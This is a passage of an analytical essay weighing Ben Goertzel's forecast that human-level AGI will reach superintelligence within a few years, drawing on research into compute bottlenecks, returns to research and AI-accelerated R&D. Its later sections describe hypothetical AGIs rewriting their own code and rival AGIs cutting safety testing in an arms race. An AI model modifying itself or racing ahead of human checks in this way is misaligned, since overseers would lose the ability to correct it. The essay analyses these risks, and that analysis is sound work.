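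Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, has given a date only about a year earlier than Goertzel's. Al-Sibai noted that in 2023 Legg repeated a forecast he had made more than a decade earlier, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Goertzel sets a high standard for AGI, which he defined in the interview with Koetsier as having the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". A forecaster with a lower standard should expect AGI sooner.

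In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put AGI five to 20 years away, though "without much confidence", according to Al-Sibai. Goertzel's 2029 falls near the early end of that range, which runs from 2028 to 2043.

Others think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that it came with the first large language models, because they could do many things nobody had trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a system can be general without being very good at anything. Goertzel requires both generality and ability, so his 2029 forecast should be judged by that stricter standard.

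## From human level to superintelligence: how the expected gap shrank

Goertzel expects a much shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence than the sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates. In 2009 he thought superhuman AI would follow human-level AI within a few years. He said much the same in Panama in 2024, though he added, according to Live Science, that an AGI might slow its own development "out of its own conservatism". In the 2026 debate he gave Shapira a more detailed timetable, in which AI becomes significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching human level and "way superhuman" one or two years later.

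If a human-level AGI started work on 1 January 2029, on Goertzel's timetable it would be significantly superhuman between July 2029 and January 2030, and far beyond people between July 2030 and January 2032. That total of 18 months to three years is still "a few years", so his estimate has shrunk only a little since 2009. His forecast differs much more from Kurzweil's, which puts the Singularity 13 years after the latest of these dates.

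Some of that gap exists because the two men are forecasting different endpoints. In Panama, Goertzel loosely defined superintelligence as AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilization. Kurzweil's hardware curve reaches that much computing power in the early 2030s, but his Singularity requires a billion times as much.

Goertzel and Kurzweil also disagree about self-improvement, which Kurzweil's calculation leaves out. Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI could revise its own code and build its own hardware, so he expects progress to speed up once one exists.

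### How an AGI would improve itself

Goertzel described three steps:

1. The AGI rewrites its own software and becomes 10 to 100 times more efficient on the computers it already has. Goertzel thinks there is plenty of room for this, because people have not come close to optimising ordinary system software such as Linux.
2. It has existing chip factories make fairly small changes, so that their chips suit AGI better. After another year or two, this might bring a further 100-fold gain.
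3. At some point it invents a new type of hardware. Goertzel gave no date or size for this gain.

Together, the first two steps amount to a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Goertzel expects this gain within three years. It would take 15 to 20 years if computing per dollar kept doubling every eighteen months, its historical rate.

However, an AGI can become more efficient without becoming more intelligent. If it becomes 100 times more efficient, its owner can run 100 copies for the price of one, or run one copy 100 times as fast. Either way, the AGI does more work of the same quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

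The owner could also use the savings to run a larger and more capable model, or the AGI could use its extra working time to find a better design. Greater efficiency might lead to greater intelligence, but the size of the gain would depend on the results of the research. Goertzel said only that if the first AGI were slightly above human level, rewriting its software would take it well above that level.

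His argument that such minds are possible is stronger. Physics allows far more information processing in a given amount of matter than a brain achieves, and evolution rarely produces the best possible design. Cheetahs run fast, for example, but nobody thinks they are the fastest runners physics permits. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how quickly an AGI would get there.

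### The essay with Loosemore

Goertzel had made a fuller case fifteen years earlier in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011), written with AI researcher Richard Loosemore. They defined an explosion as a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human level and responded to futurist Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. An AGI running at 1,000 times human speed, they wrote, could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

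They did not say how soon this would happen. The first AGI might take two months or five years to double its intelligence, and they would call even a century-long climb an explosion of sorts. The explosion would begin when a qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". To qualify, the AGI had to understand its own design well enough to improve it, and being able to run a household was not enough.

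They argued that a working AGI would attract all the investment it needed, because governments would race to finish the technology before their rivals did. This answer has held up well, since companies began spending on that scale before anyone had built an AGI.

On software complexity, they replied that an AGI which could not improve its software could move to faster hardware, which they thought was probably the quickest route. By 2026 Goertzel put software first. That is sensible, because a company can install new software almost at once, while hardware gains usually take years because they depend on factories. But it weakens the 2011 answer, since falling back on hardware will take years rather than months if the software proves hard to improve.

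On hardware, they pointed out that people can copy an AGI once it has become an expert, whereas each human expert has to learn from scratch. They conceded that if the first AGI needed a supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds of such machines in a couple of years but not a million, so the explosion would start slowly. More recent work strengthens their case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading company's computers could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, assuming that AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does now. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

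Another of the essay's arguments is now weaker. Loosemore and Goertzel noted that signals in the brain are very slow and that silicon could speed up a brain-like design a thousandfold. But an AGI built in 2029 would presumably run on fast chips from the start, so its human-level performance would already include that speed-up.

Loosemore and Goertzel's most original answer was about experiments. They argued that laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments are too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of both at once, so more intelligence should make research faster. This argument works for a modest increase in intelligence but not for a thousandfold one. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and experiments take 10%, making the thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster,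 because the experiments take as long as before. Loosemore and Goertzel hoped that an AGI would invent quicker experiments, but they accepted that this was uncertain.

A book reprinted the essay in 2012 with a reply from the futurist Peter Bishop. Loosemore and Goertzel had assumed that an AGI would understand its own design. Bishop objected that people might build one without understanding it themselves, as with neural networks. His objection looks stronger now that the leading AI systems are neural networks, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Researchers have greatly improved these networks without fully understanding them, by trying changes and measuring the results. An AGI could do the same, though it would need a lot of computing power for its experiments.

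### Whether computing power would hold it back

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Its two models of the same industry gave opposite answers. In the first, researchers could replace computers quite easily, so millions of AI researchers could speed up progress without new hardware. The second took account of the growing size of experiments at the frontier and found that extra researchers were almost useless without extra computers.

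The right model depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large systems. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and better methods might extend those predictions, but some ideas may need testing at full scale.

Chan and colleagues also note that a large training run can last three months or more, so at most two runs of that length fit in six months, or four in a year. An AGI could avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training. Continual learning would also help, but Goertzel has yet to show it at human level.

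The case for a fast step is that once AI does all of the research, better AI means more and better researchers, who in turn produce better AI. But new ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and progress speeds up. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

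Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to past AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does now within about 18 months of full automation. That is close to the speed Goertzel expects, but the assumption that nothing else would slow progress is a big one.

Tadepalli is less optimistic, because on this model an explosion requires AI both to take over more kinds of research task and to do more work on each computer. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks that still needed people would hold up the rest. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same computing time over more of them.

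The first requirement looks easy to meet, but the second is borderline. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency at a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce behind it has grown about 2.4-fold. That gives returns of 1.07, barely above 1. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, 49% of the runs led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which would make an explosion harder.

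At Tadepalli's estimated rate of 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes two and a half years and a 100-fold gain takes five. To fit either into the six to 12 months of Goertzel's first step, an AGI would have to improve efficiency 2.5 to ten times as fast as people recently have. The lower figure seems within reach for a system with millions of expert copies, but the higher one also requires experiments to be cheap and quick.

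Goertzel's second step looks harder. A 100-fold gain from better chips would take about ten years at the historical rate, but he allows one or two. His plan to adjust existing factories would avoid the wait for new ones, but somebody would still have to make the new chips in large numbers and install them.

### What AI already does for AI research

AI had begun to speed up its own development by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported METR's main estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

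The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's researchers disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

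Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must have become for the pace of AI progress to double. Some of that progress comes from training models on more computers, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Software research needs both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must have become four to nine times faster. Cotra raised the figure to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

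Cotra concluded that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is probably the best current evidence for Goertzel's forecast, because the feedback he predicted has begun before human-level AGI exists. But in Cotra's calculation, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. Much of the difference is due to the limited supply of computers for experiments and training, which will still be scarce when the researchers are AGIs.

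Another difficulty is that OpenAI's agents still often fail to finish research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often they succeed. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

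The agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. That code helps determine how efficiently a model uses its hardware, so the agents were weak at the kind of work Goertzel's first step requires. He could fairly reply that these agents are not human-level AGIs, and that their success rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

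Lambert (2026) takes a position between these views in *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that coding assistants have made AI research much easier, and in March he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he does not think self-improvement will lead to a sudden takeoff.

### Caution and the arms race

Goertzel told Shapira that he expected the first stage to take six to 12 months rather than a week only because the AGI might be wary of altering itself. He said he would be careful too if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron. His explanation leaves out the time needed for experiments and training, so his estimate is probably too short even for an AGI with no fear of damaging itself.

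Such caution makes sense because Goertzel has not managed to show that a system just at human level could keep its goals while changing its own code. He believes he has shown this mathematically for a sufficiently intelligent system, which could simulate the effects of each change first. An early AGI could still try out changes on a copy, as OmegaClaw does, but a short trial might miss a fault that appears later. It would therefore need to be most careful at this stage, when its tests are least reliable.

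In an arms race, an AGI that took such care would fall behind. Suppose two rival AGIs can each make themselves 10% more capable with every upgrade, but one tests each upgrade for four weeks and the other for only one. After 24 weeks, the careful AGI has made six upgrades and is about 1.8 times as capable as when it started, while its rival has made 24 and is almost ten times as capable. The careful AGI's owners would be under great pressure to cut back on testing. Goertzel fears this kind of contest between an American AGI and a Chinese one, and he considers the period between human level and superintelligence the most dangerous.

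In 2011 Goertzel and Loosemore counted on rivalry between nations to fund an intelligence explosion. The same rivalry could remove the caution that he now relies on to slow one down. Goertzel is also in the race. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, he said yes, because he thought his own group would get there first anyway.
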